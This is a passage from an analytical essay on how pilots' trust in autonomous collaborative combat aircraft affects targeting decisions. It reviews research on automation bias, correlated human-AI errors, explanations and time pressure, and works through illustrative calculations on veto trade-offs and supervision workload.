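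Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust, meaning that people formed an impression from the first few recommendations and kept it when the accuracy changed. However, the paper's design table and its description of the results agree on which recommendations were accurate only for missions 1 and 2, and disagree for missions 3 and 4. The last column of the table below applies the counting rule described earlier to the version in the results. It averages the success rate that an unbiased observer would expect after each of the five recommendations, with the count restarting in each mission.

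| Mission | Design table | Description of results | Unbiased observer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bad, then 2 good | 3 bad, then 2 good | 31% |
| 2 | 5 good | 5 good | 78% |
| 3 | 5 bad | 3 good, then 2 bad | 69% |
| 4 | 2 good, then 3 bad | 5 bad | 22% |

The disagreement matters because the researchers grouped missions 2 and 3 together as "good". If the design table is right, participants trusted a system that was always right about as much as one that was always wrong, even though they kept receiving reports that corrected them. That is hard to believe, so the description of the results is probably closer to what happened. Swapping the labels of missions 3 and 4 would not fully fix the table, because the mixed mission would still have two good recommendations instead of the three given in the results.

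Even if the description is correct, the experiment doesn't establish anchoring. The unbiased observer has no anchor, yet her averages fall into the same two groups as the participants' trust, with missions 2 and 3 high and missions 1 and 4 low. The mission that began well had more good recommendations in total than the one that began badly, and its good ones came early enough to affect most of the ratings. To detect anchoring, researchers would need to compare the final ratings from missions with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations in opposite orders.

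### Does trust go with better decisions?

The continuous trust ratings did not correlate significantly with participants' performance. Participants also filled in a questionnaire after each mission, and the researchers combined its positively worded items into one score. This score correlated significantly with how often participants followed the recommendations (0.48) and with how accurately they classified (0.41), accounting for about 17 percent of the variation in accuracy. The paper's discussion describes both trust measures as related to performance, but its results do not show this for the continuous ratings.

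The quality of the recommendations could alone explain the 0.41, even if trust does not make pilots better at finding targets. When the software was right, people who followed it classified more targets correctly and also had good reason to trust it. Trust and the number of correct classifications both fell when it was wrong. The calculation also treats 81 missions as separate observations although only 28 people flew them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

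High trust should help when the advice is good and hurt when it is bad, so a single correlation across all missions mixes two opposite effects. A better test would group missions by quality and measure how often people followed good recommendations and rejected bad ones, as Schemmer's two rates do.

The comparison between pilots and non-pilots has a similar weakness. The pilots scored higher on a questionnaire about general tendency to trust technology (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5), but they were also older, with an average age of 50 against 33. Either flying experience or age could explain the difference in scores.

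Heart rate was even less informative. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wrist sensors, and usable data came only from pilots. Their heart rates around each report showed a statistically significant difference from the rest of the mission, but it was tiny compared with the normal variation.

Workload had less effect than the researchers expected. In mission 1, people who reported a higher workload followed fewer recommendations and classified targets less accurately, but the researchers found no such correlation in the other missions. They suggest that the hostile boats weren't demanding enough. Five possible targets in 15 minutes is also a gentle pace, at one every three minutes. (A French experiment on validating targets, which comes up later, bears more directly on time pressure.)

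### Collaborative combat aircraft in December 2026

In October 2025, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20, an older drone standing in for the new collaborative combat aircraft, on a mock mission over Nevada. General Atomics, the drone's maker, paid for the demonstration, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. In June 2026, the US Air Force ordered two types of the new aircraft into production, General Atomics's FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. Test versions of both flew beside crewed fighters that summer, but the fighters' pilots did not control them.

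That changed with the F-22 pilot's flight in early October. D'Urso reports that the YFQ-44A's software carried out the pilot's orders, performing what the Air Force called dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that in November these jets flew in a formation of several aircraft for the first time and practised tactics against opponents beyond visual range. Shield AI's Hivemind software controlled the jets.

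Both types have also fired missiles, the YFQ-44A in July and the YFQ-42A in November. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that both shots were at digital targets over the Mojave Desert. The shots show that the aircraft can release a weapon, but nobody had to work out whether a real object on the ground was a launcher.

The aircraft are now undergoing their largest evaluations to date, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, report that two jets of each type flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, where they will join a larger force of crewed fighters.

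Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, who directs operations for the unit preparing the jets for service, said in September that such exercises are where "you get the intangibles like trust in the CCA". He contrasted these intangibles with technical questions, such as whether the button for designating a target works. He is probably right that flying together will make pilots more willing to use the jets, but their willingness would not show that the jets deserve trust. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would release only "limited details" after the exercise, and it declined to discuss the outcomes it wants.

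The public record of these aircraft therefore consists mostly of milestones and officials' opinions. A milestone such as the October flight shows what a jet did once, whereas Scielzo and Lin changed the quality of the advice and measured how trust changed.

Lt. Gen. Cropsey's warning in December is also an opinion, though he is well placed to know. Speaking about military operators in general, he said that a "massive cognitive load" was overwhelming them. Trevithick quotes him as saying that with uncrewed jets, "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". The load will depend partly on how many jets each pilot directs, which the Air Force has not made clear. Past proposals range from three to eight, and the October test used one.

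Cropsey wants the pilot's choice to be "largely intuitive". The system he describes would tell the pilot where to point and "what to shoot". DARPA left the choice of targets to a person and the manoeuvring to the machine. Cropsey's system would also help to choose the target, so the pilot would need to trust its advice on targets as well as its flying.

Making that choice simple means showing the pilot less information. The participants in CAE's simulator saw one confidence score, but they could open the separate sensor readings when they doubted it. A pilot with eight jets and a few seconds would probably see only the score. She would have less to read, but also less chance of noticing that one jet's camera reading conflicts with the others.

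## Why can people decide badly with a machine whose behaviour they trust?

A pilot who sees only the jet's confidence score for a target has to accept it or rely on what she can see for herself. Her trust in the jet's flying doesn't help her choose. Even knowing exactly how often its target recognition is right helps only up to a point, because she may still not know whether it is right about this particular target.

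### What a person can add to a better machine

Suppose the pilot and the software each judge whether a vehicle is a launcher. She is right 80 percent of the time and the software 90 percent. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to misjudge a vehicle that the software has misjudged than any other. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of cases, and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent. They disagree in the remaining 26 percent. If *q* is the share of disagreements in which she ends up backing the right answer, their accuracy together is

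0.72 + 0.26*q*.

The software is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, so if she always accepts its answer, *q* is 69 percent and she is as accurate as the software. She is more accurate only if *q* is above 69 percent.

| How the pilot settles disagreements | *q* | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 31% | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 85% |
| Always accepts the software's answer | 69% | 90% |
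| Backs the right answer four times in five | 80% | 93% |
| Always backs the right answer | 100% | 98% |

More trust raises her accuracy only until she always accepts the software's answer. To get beyond 90 percent, she has to recognise when the software is probably wrong.

Dust could help her do that. Out of 1,000 vehicles, she and the software disagree about 260, and the software is right about 180 of those. Suppose dust is blowing in 48 of the 80 cases where the software is wrong and in 18 of the 180 where it is right. If she overrules it only in dust, she corrects 48 mistakes and makes 18 new ones, which raises her accuracy to 93 percent. A cue is worth acting on only if it is more than 2.25 times as common when the software is wrong as when it is right, because the software is right in 2.25 times as many disagreements as she is.

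### Do people and AI decide better together?

In experiments, people usually fall short of this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, on the scale used earlier for human and artificial partners), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

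People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, both with the same design. The last two columns below come from applying the formula's reasoning to that study's figures, assuming independent errors. They cover only cases where the person or the AI was right, but not both.

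| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Such cases settled correctly | Needed to match the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 60% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | 86% | 61% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That fits the bird result, where people did better than they could have by always keeping their own answers. Part of the pattern could have a simpler cause. People made the final decision in over 95 percent of the systems, and if they tend to favour their own answers, this reduces their accuracy only a little when they are usually right, but a lot when the AI is usually right.

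Newer studies give a similar overall result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for experiments involving generative AI and extract the results from 420 papers, very few of which were in the 2024 review. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

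The choice of baseline may slightly exaggerate the deficit, because the better of two measured averages tends to be one that chance has pushed up. With 50 people in each group and no real differences, this would produce a *g* of about −0.08, which is too small to explain either average effect. Results also vary too widely between experiments for either average effect to predict how a particular pilot would do with a particular jet.

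The losses also depend on the kind of task. In the 2024 review they came from choices between fixed options (−0.27), which is also the kind of choice a person makes when approving or rejecting a target. Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that was not statistically significant (0.19).

### Trust that spreads between functions

The pilot has mostly seen the jet fly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people carry their opinion of a system from one task to the next. They had 240 people use a simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures, in random order. They scripted its answers to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures.

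Participants estimated the assistant's accuracy before each task and after every answer. When their final estimate for one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. At that rate, a pilot who has not yet seen any of the jet's proposals would expect its target recognition to be 12 to 16 points better if she rated its flying at 95 instead of 55.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict, since a developer who has built one function well may have built the others well, and participants had little other evidence. But the pilot should carry over very little trust if one program flies the jet and another identifies targets, or if she already has test results for the recognition software.

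Distrust can spread in the same way. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability. If a drone's flying were 99 percent reliable and its target recognition 70 percent reliable, a pilot who did this would expect about 85 percent from each. She would watch the flying too closely and the target proposals not closely enough.

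The effect also appears when people only imagine a failure. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 people to picture themselves on an airliner. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake also reported less trust in the autopilot, flaps and landing gear. A survey of 120 people about a rental car with a faulty fuel light gave a similar result. Some of this loss of trust is sensible, because one fault may be a sign of poor maintenance. The surveys can't separate that inference from a general bad feeling, although people who disliked automation failures more also lost more trust in the devices that still worked.

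These results conflict with the simulator study in which one unreliable drone did not lower fighter pilots' trust in the other three. The pilots' experience may explain the difference, or it may be easier to keep separate opinions of four aircraft than of several gauges. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, say it is unresolved whether people distinguish between independent subsystems.

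### Mistakes that nobody sees

Experience could correct a pilot who overrates the jet's target recognition, but only if she finds out when it was wrong. After a mistaken strike, too little of the vehicle may be left to identify, and a vehicle she decides not to attack drives away.

Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues had much better conditions for learning, because they saw the correct answer after every trial. They still changed their estimates only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability with new evidence.

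Slow learning and missing feedback make each other worse. Suppose the software is right 60 percent of the time, but the pilot starts out expecting 90 percent, as firmly as if she had seen it succeed in 18 cases out of 20. If she learns the truth about the next 20 proposals, 12 of which are right, her estimate should fall to (18 + 12) / (20 + 20), or 75 percent. If she adjusts half as much as she should, it falls only to about 83 percent. If she adjusts half as much and learns the truth about only two of the 20, it will still be about 89 percent on average.

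### Fewer checks

A good record also gives people less reason to check the machine. Researchers call it complacency when operators check too little, typically because other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for information. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't alert them. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* made an error of omission when they took an alarm's silence to mean that the ship was on course.

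*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and concludes that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. It finds that practice alone does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

People can make worse decisions with a more reliable machine. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The consistent behaviour that builds trust therefore also makes people less likely to catch the machine's rare mistakes.

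Checking less is often reasonable, though. If each check takes 10 seconds and the jet gets one turn in a thousand wrong, the pilot will spend nearly three hours checking for every bad turn she finds. If the software proposes the wrong target one time in ten, she will spend only 100 seconds for every bad proposal she finds. She should check the turns rarely and the proposals nearly always. But months of uneventful flying may teach her a habit of not checking, which she then applies to both.

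Complacency also undermines the calculation at the start of this section, which depends on her forming her own view of each vehicle. If she only reads the software's answer, she never disagrees with it and can't correct its mistakes.

Direct evidence from soldiers is scarce but fairly encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave a target identification task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. The cadets answered, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Kahn and colleagues think the academy's teaching about AI may have helped, but they can't rule out other differences between cadets and civilians. The survey also took only 12 minutes, which is too short for anyone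 to become complacent.

A less encouraging trial, described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, gave 44 doctors six fictitious cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one randomly chosen group. About 70 percent of the doctors in each group consulted it, and the group with the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse about their diagnoses. The training did not remove the harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

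### Errors in common

It was optimistic to assume that the pilot and the software make independent errors. Both may be using the same blurred camera picture, and a crane lorry that looks like a launcher to her may also have looked like one to the people who labelled the software's training images.

Suppose she is still right 80 percent of the time and the software 90 percent, but both are wrong in 8 percent of cases instead of 2. They are then both right in 78 percent of cases and disagree in 14 percent. The software is right in 12 of every 14 disagreements, so she has to settle 86 percent of them correctly to match its accuracy. Even if she settled them all correctly, she would be right in only 92 percent of cases. Software that was right 85 percent of the time but made independent errors would raise that maximum to 97 percent, so the less accurate program could be more useful to a pilot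 who can tell when it is wrong.

Shared errors also make agreement less informative. A pilot who agrees with the software has a 97 percent chance of being right if their errors are independent, but only 91 percent with the shared errors in this example. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use the term "correlation neglect" for treating a machine's advice as independent when it rests on the same evidence as one's own view. A pilot who does this will be most overconfident when the same picture has led both her and the software into error.

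Agarwal and colleagues found this mistake among radiologists, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists ignored the overlap between their own information and the AI's predictions, and gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to assign each case to either a person or the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance.

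When people and machines make different errors, combining them can work well. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that included both humans and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because their different errors partly cancelled out. This is compatible with the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found, because the analysis pooled answers from several sources, whereas in most of the experiments they examined, one person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision.

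### Explanations that persuade

An experiment on diagnosing skin conditions from images suggests that explanations meant to help the pilot tell when the software is wrong can lead to worse decisions. DHInsights reports that people without medical training saw an AI diagnosis with an explanation from a language model, with similar example images, or on its own. When the diagnosis was right, the language model's explanations improved their accuracy by 13.4 percent, more than the alternatives did. When it was wrong, the explanations caused the largest fall in accuracy, 21.1 percent.

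The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. Dust over the camera can show the pilot that the advice may be bad. An explanation can do this only if it looks different when the advice is bad, but a language model can explain a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a correct one.

If both figures are changes in percentage points from the same starting accuracy, these explanations would still help overall whenever the AI was right more than 61 percent of the time. This may be why Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when it explained itself. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) and concluded that explanations often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Putting more effort into verifying the AI's answers did make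 people less complacent.

### What joint work requires

A pilot who checks every proposal can still go wrong if she and the jet have different information. For example, the jet's camera may have recorded several people climbing into the back of the vehicle, while the pilot has heard on the radio that a friendly patrol is using a local lorry. The jet's message contains only a classification and a score, so she doesn't know about the passengers, and the software has no record of the radio call. The strike could then kill the patrol even if the camera, the recognition software and the pilot were all highly reliable.

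In a 2004 paper, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein and colleagues described what people need to work together on interdependent tasks. The people involved must commit to a common goal and have common ground, meaning knowledge and assumptions that they share and know they share. They must also be able to predict one another's actions and redirect one another when circumstances change.

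In *Coactive Design* (2014), Johnson and colleagues turned similar ideas into a method for designing robots. Designers go through a task step by step and work out what the person and the robot each need to observe, predict and change about the other. Designers who applied this method to the strike would probably find that the pilot needs to see what the camera recorded and needs a way to tell the software about the patrol.

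Reliable flying provides only part of this. It lets the pilot predict the jet's next turn, but it doesn't show her what the software has taken into account. If she can only approve or reject a proposal, she can't redirect the jet, for example by sending it back to look for passengers. The software must also be able to predict what she will do. If its planned turn for another look relies on her holding her course, and she turns to look for herself, the two aircraft could end up too close together even if both are flown well.

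The case for these requirements rests more on accident reports and analysis of how teams work than on experiments that measured the requirements' effect. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI working together performed better, relative to whichever of the two did better alone, when they divided the work. But the researchers tested many such factors separately, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. Coordination also takes attention away from other tasks, as when a pilot reads about passengers instead of watching the sky.

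### Tool or teammate?

*Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) summarises some researchers' objection that calling AI a teammate may give people misleading or dangerous expectations. They think designers should present it as a tool, or as a very capable "supertool". A human wingman who noticed children beside the vehicle would mention them without being asked. If the jet gives no such warning, a pilot who thinks of it as a teammate might conclude that there are no children, when nobody has built the software to look for them.

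Cohen and colleagues reply that the critics confuse how human a machine seems with how the person and the machine work together. People may say "please" to a machine and still regard it as an object. Cohen and colleagues use "teamness" to mean the extent to which a person and a machine interact to produce results that nobody could divide into separate contributions. Their example is a 2005 chess contest in which amateurs working with computers beat both grandmasters and chess programs.

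The reply is right that a pilot and a jet can depend on each other whatever the pilot calls the jet, and that a supertool would also have to show her what its camera recorded. But the reply doesn't remove the worry about expectations, because Cohen and colleagues themselves accept that human-like interaction may lead people to see a machine as a teammate. People in the group experiment described earlier cooperated with an AI though they saw it more as a tool, so designers may lose little by avoiding the word "teammate".

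### When deferring is best

For some tasks, the person should let the machine decide. If the pilot is right 80 percent of the time and the software 99 percent, with independent errors, she would have to settle more than 96 percent of their disagreements correctly to do better than the software alone. Few people could do that without information that the software lacks. Cohen and colleagues suggest that face matching at airports may be such a task, since software already does it more accurately than people and an officer who can veto its decisions may make the results worse.

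Refusing to defer can be disastrous. In 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. (What haste does to such decisions is the subject of the next section.)

A person can be worth keeping even if she lowers overall accuracy. In the earlier example, the pilot is right 80 percent of the time and the software is right 90 percent of the time. If these rates apply equally to launchers and harmless vehicles, and the jet may strike only when both independently identify a launcher, the number of harmless vehicles attacked falls from 10 in 100 with the software alone to 2 in 100. The number of launchers attacked also falls, from 90 in 100 to 72.

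Her veto prevents 8 wrongful strikes but lets 18 launchers escape. A commander who thinks that killing bystanders is much worse than letting a launcher escape should accept that trade-off, but she gets it only if she looks at each vehicle herself. If she has stopped looking because the jet flies well, she will approve all 10 wrongful strikes.

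## What does time pressure do to shared decisions?

Checking a proposed target takes time. Suppose the jet reports a launcher that will reach a tunnel in 20 seconds. In that time, the pilot can perhaps glance at one picture. With five minutes, she could open the separate sensor readings, send the jet round for another pass, ask what the software took for a missile tube and call her commander. The software doesn't need the extra time, so its advice is the same in both cases, but the shorter deadline leaves her fewer ways to find out whether it is wrong.

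### What people stop doing

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to search each X-ray image of a bag for a gun or knife. Participants uncovered the image piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it each person had seen. Those with 5 seconds saw less of a safe bag before declaring it safe.

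Most of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. People with 10 seconds to search found weapons equally well in any quarter, but people with 5 seconds were 4.8 percentage points less accurate when a weapon was outside the usual one, because they had learned where to look and had little time to look elsewhere. A hurried pilot might likewise assume a vehicle is the same kind as the last ten, and not notice that she has entered an area where farmers drive crane lorries.

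Time pressure also leaves people less time to examine the reasons behind automated advice. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. People used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Making the aid more transparent improved their decisions but did not eliminate the effect of time pressure.

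### When haste increases reliance

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. Hurried participants depended on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. In a related experiment published the same year, Rice and Keller found that people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried people followed it and did at least as well as the aid.

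In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues measured how often people in a hurry accept bad advice. In their second experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary aliens by working through a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine in about 60 percent of puzzles, a second-best one in 20 percent and a wrong one in 20 percent. In half of the conditions, an on-screen timer suggested a limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Some people saw the AI's answer at once, and others saw it only after giving their own.

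| | Accuracy, unhurried | Accuracy, hurried | Bad advice accepted, unhurried | Bad advice accepted, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| AI's answer shown at once | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
| AI's answer shown after the person's own | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

"Bad advice" here includes the second-best medicines, which earned half marks. When people saw the AI's answer immediately, time pressure raised the share of bad advice they accepted by 18 percentage points. Two in five recommendations were bad, so this meant about seven more mistakes per hundred puzzles. But their accuracy fell by 3 points under time pressure, compared with 15 points for people without AI.

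An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues did not find a significant increase. Its 159 participants each alternated between hurried and unhurried blocks, and those who had worked under time pressure kept answering quickly after it was removed, which may have hidden the effect. This also suggests that a pilot who learns to approve proposals quickly on busy missions could keep doing so when she has time to examine them.

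Experts show a similar pattern. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts relied on the AI more when they had limited time. In about 7 percent of cases, they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after bad advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI may not have caused all of these changes, because experts who judge the same image twice don't always give the same estimate.

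### When it doesn't

The luggage screeners did not rely on their aid more when they were hurried. The aid was right 85 percent of the time. The screeners were right 88 percent of the time without it and 86 percent with it, so they had little to gain by following it. Rieger and colleagues add that earlier experiments put people under much greater time pressure, which may have left them no choice but to rely on the aid.

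Time pressure can reduce people's reliance on an AI if it comes after they have given their own answer. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI more when they had longer to reconsider. Shortening the time to study the problem had no consistent effect.

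These results make sense if hurried people settle for whichever answer takes the least work. That is usually the machine's answer if it is on the screen when they start, but their own if they have already committed to one. A hurried pilot who sees the jet's proposal first is therefore more likely to accept it.

The claim that time pressure increases reliance is too simple, although some researchers now treat it as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a new measure of reliance on AI and tests it by giving programmers either one hour or four to build a web application. The test assumes that the one-hour group will rely on AI more, so the measure should be higher for that group. If it were not, the assumption might be wrong rather than the measure.

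### When following the machine more is an improvement

Suppose a pilot classifies 85 percent of vehicles correctly when she has half a minute and 65 percent when she has three seconds. The software is right 75 percent of the time however long she has, and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong. With half a minute, she should rely on her own judgement. With three seconds, she should accept the software's answer, which raises her accuracy from 65 to 75 percent. Her trust in the software need not change. She relies on it more because she is less accurate when rushed, and a researcher who took this as a sign of growing trust would be mistaken.

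Following the software is better than deciding alone in a hurry, but she would be 10 points more accurate if she could wait.

Real people fall far short of this ideal when matching faces. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of face photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both were of the same person. Participants answered, saw a simulated recognition system's answer and could then change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

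Participants' first answers were right about 63 percent of the time after 2 seconds and 68 percent after 10. With the system's help, accuracy rose to 78 and 80 percent. The help therefore improved accuracy most for the people with the least time, but everyone would have done better by accepting every answer the system gave.

People switched answers about 20 percent more often after 2 seconds than after 10. Much of this may be because their first answers were also wrong about 15 percent more often, which gave them more to correct. Hua and colleagues did not find that haste made people accept significantly more of the system's mistakes. But the system made only two mistakes at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

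The pilot also has to know what happens if she doesn't answer in time. In the luggage experiment, silence counted as "no weapon", which may partly explain why haste led to more missed weapons than false alarms. A hurried pilot will let some launchers escape if silence counts as refusal, and will attack vehicles she never looked at if it counts as consent.

### Soldiers and aircrew against the clock

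Two recent experiments put military participants in a position closer to hers. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 Belgian cadets and officers to decide on simulated drone strikes within 4 or 15 seconds, with and without AI advice. Some scenarios set a military advantage against likely harm to civilians or infrastructure. Participants rated how responsible they felt for each decision on a scale from −100 to 100.

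The average responsibility rating was 75 without AI and 69 with it. It was 73 when people had 15 seconds to decide and 71 when they had 4. Both differences are statistically significant but small. Salatino and colleagues connect the effect of haste with overreliance on machines, but they report no effect of haste on how often people attacked, and no sign that haste lowered the ratings more when the AI was advising. The result is better evidence that people feel slightly less responsible for rushed choices, with or without AI, than that haste makes them rely too much on machines.

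The other experiment tested whether aircrew can judge proposals from uncrewed aircraft while flying. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), 40 military aircrew with an average age of about 24 flew a simulated fighter in virtual reality, following the terrain at low altitude for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, a tone and a yellow flash announced a proposal from an uncrewed aircraft. A display showed a target and a reference object, with a sentence about where one lay relative to the other. The aircrew had up to 10 seconds to mark the sentence correct or incorrect, and half of the sentences were incorrect.

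After the first flight, 18 of the aircrew trained for about 45 minutes at an ordinary computer. They judged 160 more propositions without flying, and after each one they learned whether they had been right and saw a compass that helped explain the answer. The other 22 did no training. Everyone flew again 24 hours after the first session.

| | Errors, first flight | Errors, second flight | Seconds per answer, first flight | Seconds per answer, second flight |
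|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 48% | 25% | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Untrained | 51% | 43% | 7.9 | 7.1 |

On the first flight, both groups were wrong about half the time, as they would have been if they had tossed a coin or approved everything. At that level of accuracy, a pilot's approval adds nothing to the machine's proposal, although it may reassure her commander that a human has checked it.

Training helped the aircrew a great deal, making them both faster and more accurate. The untrained group's smaller improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant. Workload ratings fell by similar amounts in both groups, probably because everyone was getting used to the simulator, so the training itself did not make the mission feel noticeably easier.

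A pilot who misjudges 25 percent of a good machine's proposals could still add more mistakes than she prevents. Suppose software makes 200 proposals, of which 180 are right, and a trained pilot misjudges a quarter of both the right and the wrong ones. She rejects 45 good proposals and approves 5 bad ones, making 50 mistakes. Approving everything would have produced only 20 mistakes, but all 20 would have been wrongful strikes, compared with 5 under her check. As with the veto in the earlier example, her check may still be worth having.

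The experiment can't show how time pressure affected these aircrew, because nobody flew without the 10-second limit. They might have found the task almost as hard with a minute to answer. It also can't show whether they trusted the uncrewed aircraft too much, because Hurault and colleagues did not measure trust or report separately how often people accepted false propositions and how often they rejected true ones. Nor did they report how well people flew while answering. The task, checking a sentence against a picture, was also simpler than deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher and whether to destroy it.

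### A time budget

The aircrew's answer times allow a rough estimate of how many aircraft one pilot could supervise. The share of her time that proposals take up is

number of aircraft × seconds per answer ÷ seconds between requests from each aircraft.

In the experiment, one request every 90 seconds took up about 8 percent of the time before training and 7 percent after. As a made-up example, suppose each aircraft instead asks once every 30 seconds.

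| Aircraft | At 7.5 seconds per answer | At 6 seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 100% | 80% |
| 8 | 200% | 160% |

With four aircraft, the untrained pilot would spend all her time answering and have none left to fly. Training would free a fifth of her time. With eight aircraft, she could not keep up even with training. This is one form of the flood of data that Cropsey warned about.

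Even when answering requests takes up only 80 percent of her time, the aircraft may wait too long. If the four aircraft send their requests at random moments and each answer takes exactly 6 seconds, queueing theory gives an average wait of 12 seconds before she starts on a request. In the French experiment, a proposition disappeared after 10 seconds. With two aircraft, the average wait would be 2 seconds.

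The illustration understates the time pressure on the pilot because it leaves out the time she needs to return to flying after each answer and assumes that a real target takes no longer to judge than a sentence about a picture. But jets that find a target only every few minutes would leave her plenty of time. The rate of requests matters as much as the number of aircraft, and it is partly a choice, so much of a pilot's haste could come from her own side's machines rather than from the enemy.

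### Two accidents with opposite lessons

One response to a lack of time is to let the machine act. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Navy commander's paper for the Naval War College, opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer. The ship's Aegis system could fire on its own, but the crew has set it to wait for permission. Supersonic missiles arrive less than five seconds after the alarm, and the ship is lost. Montgomery argues that policies requiring human judgement rest on "outdated assumptions about the availability of time".

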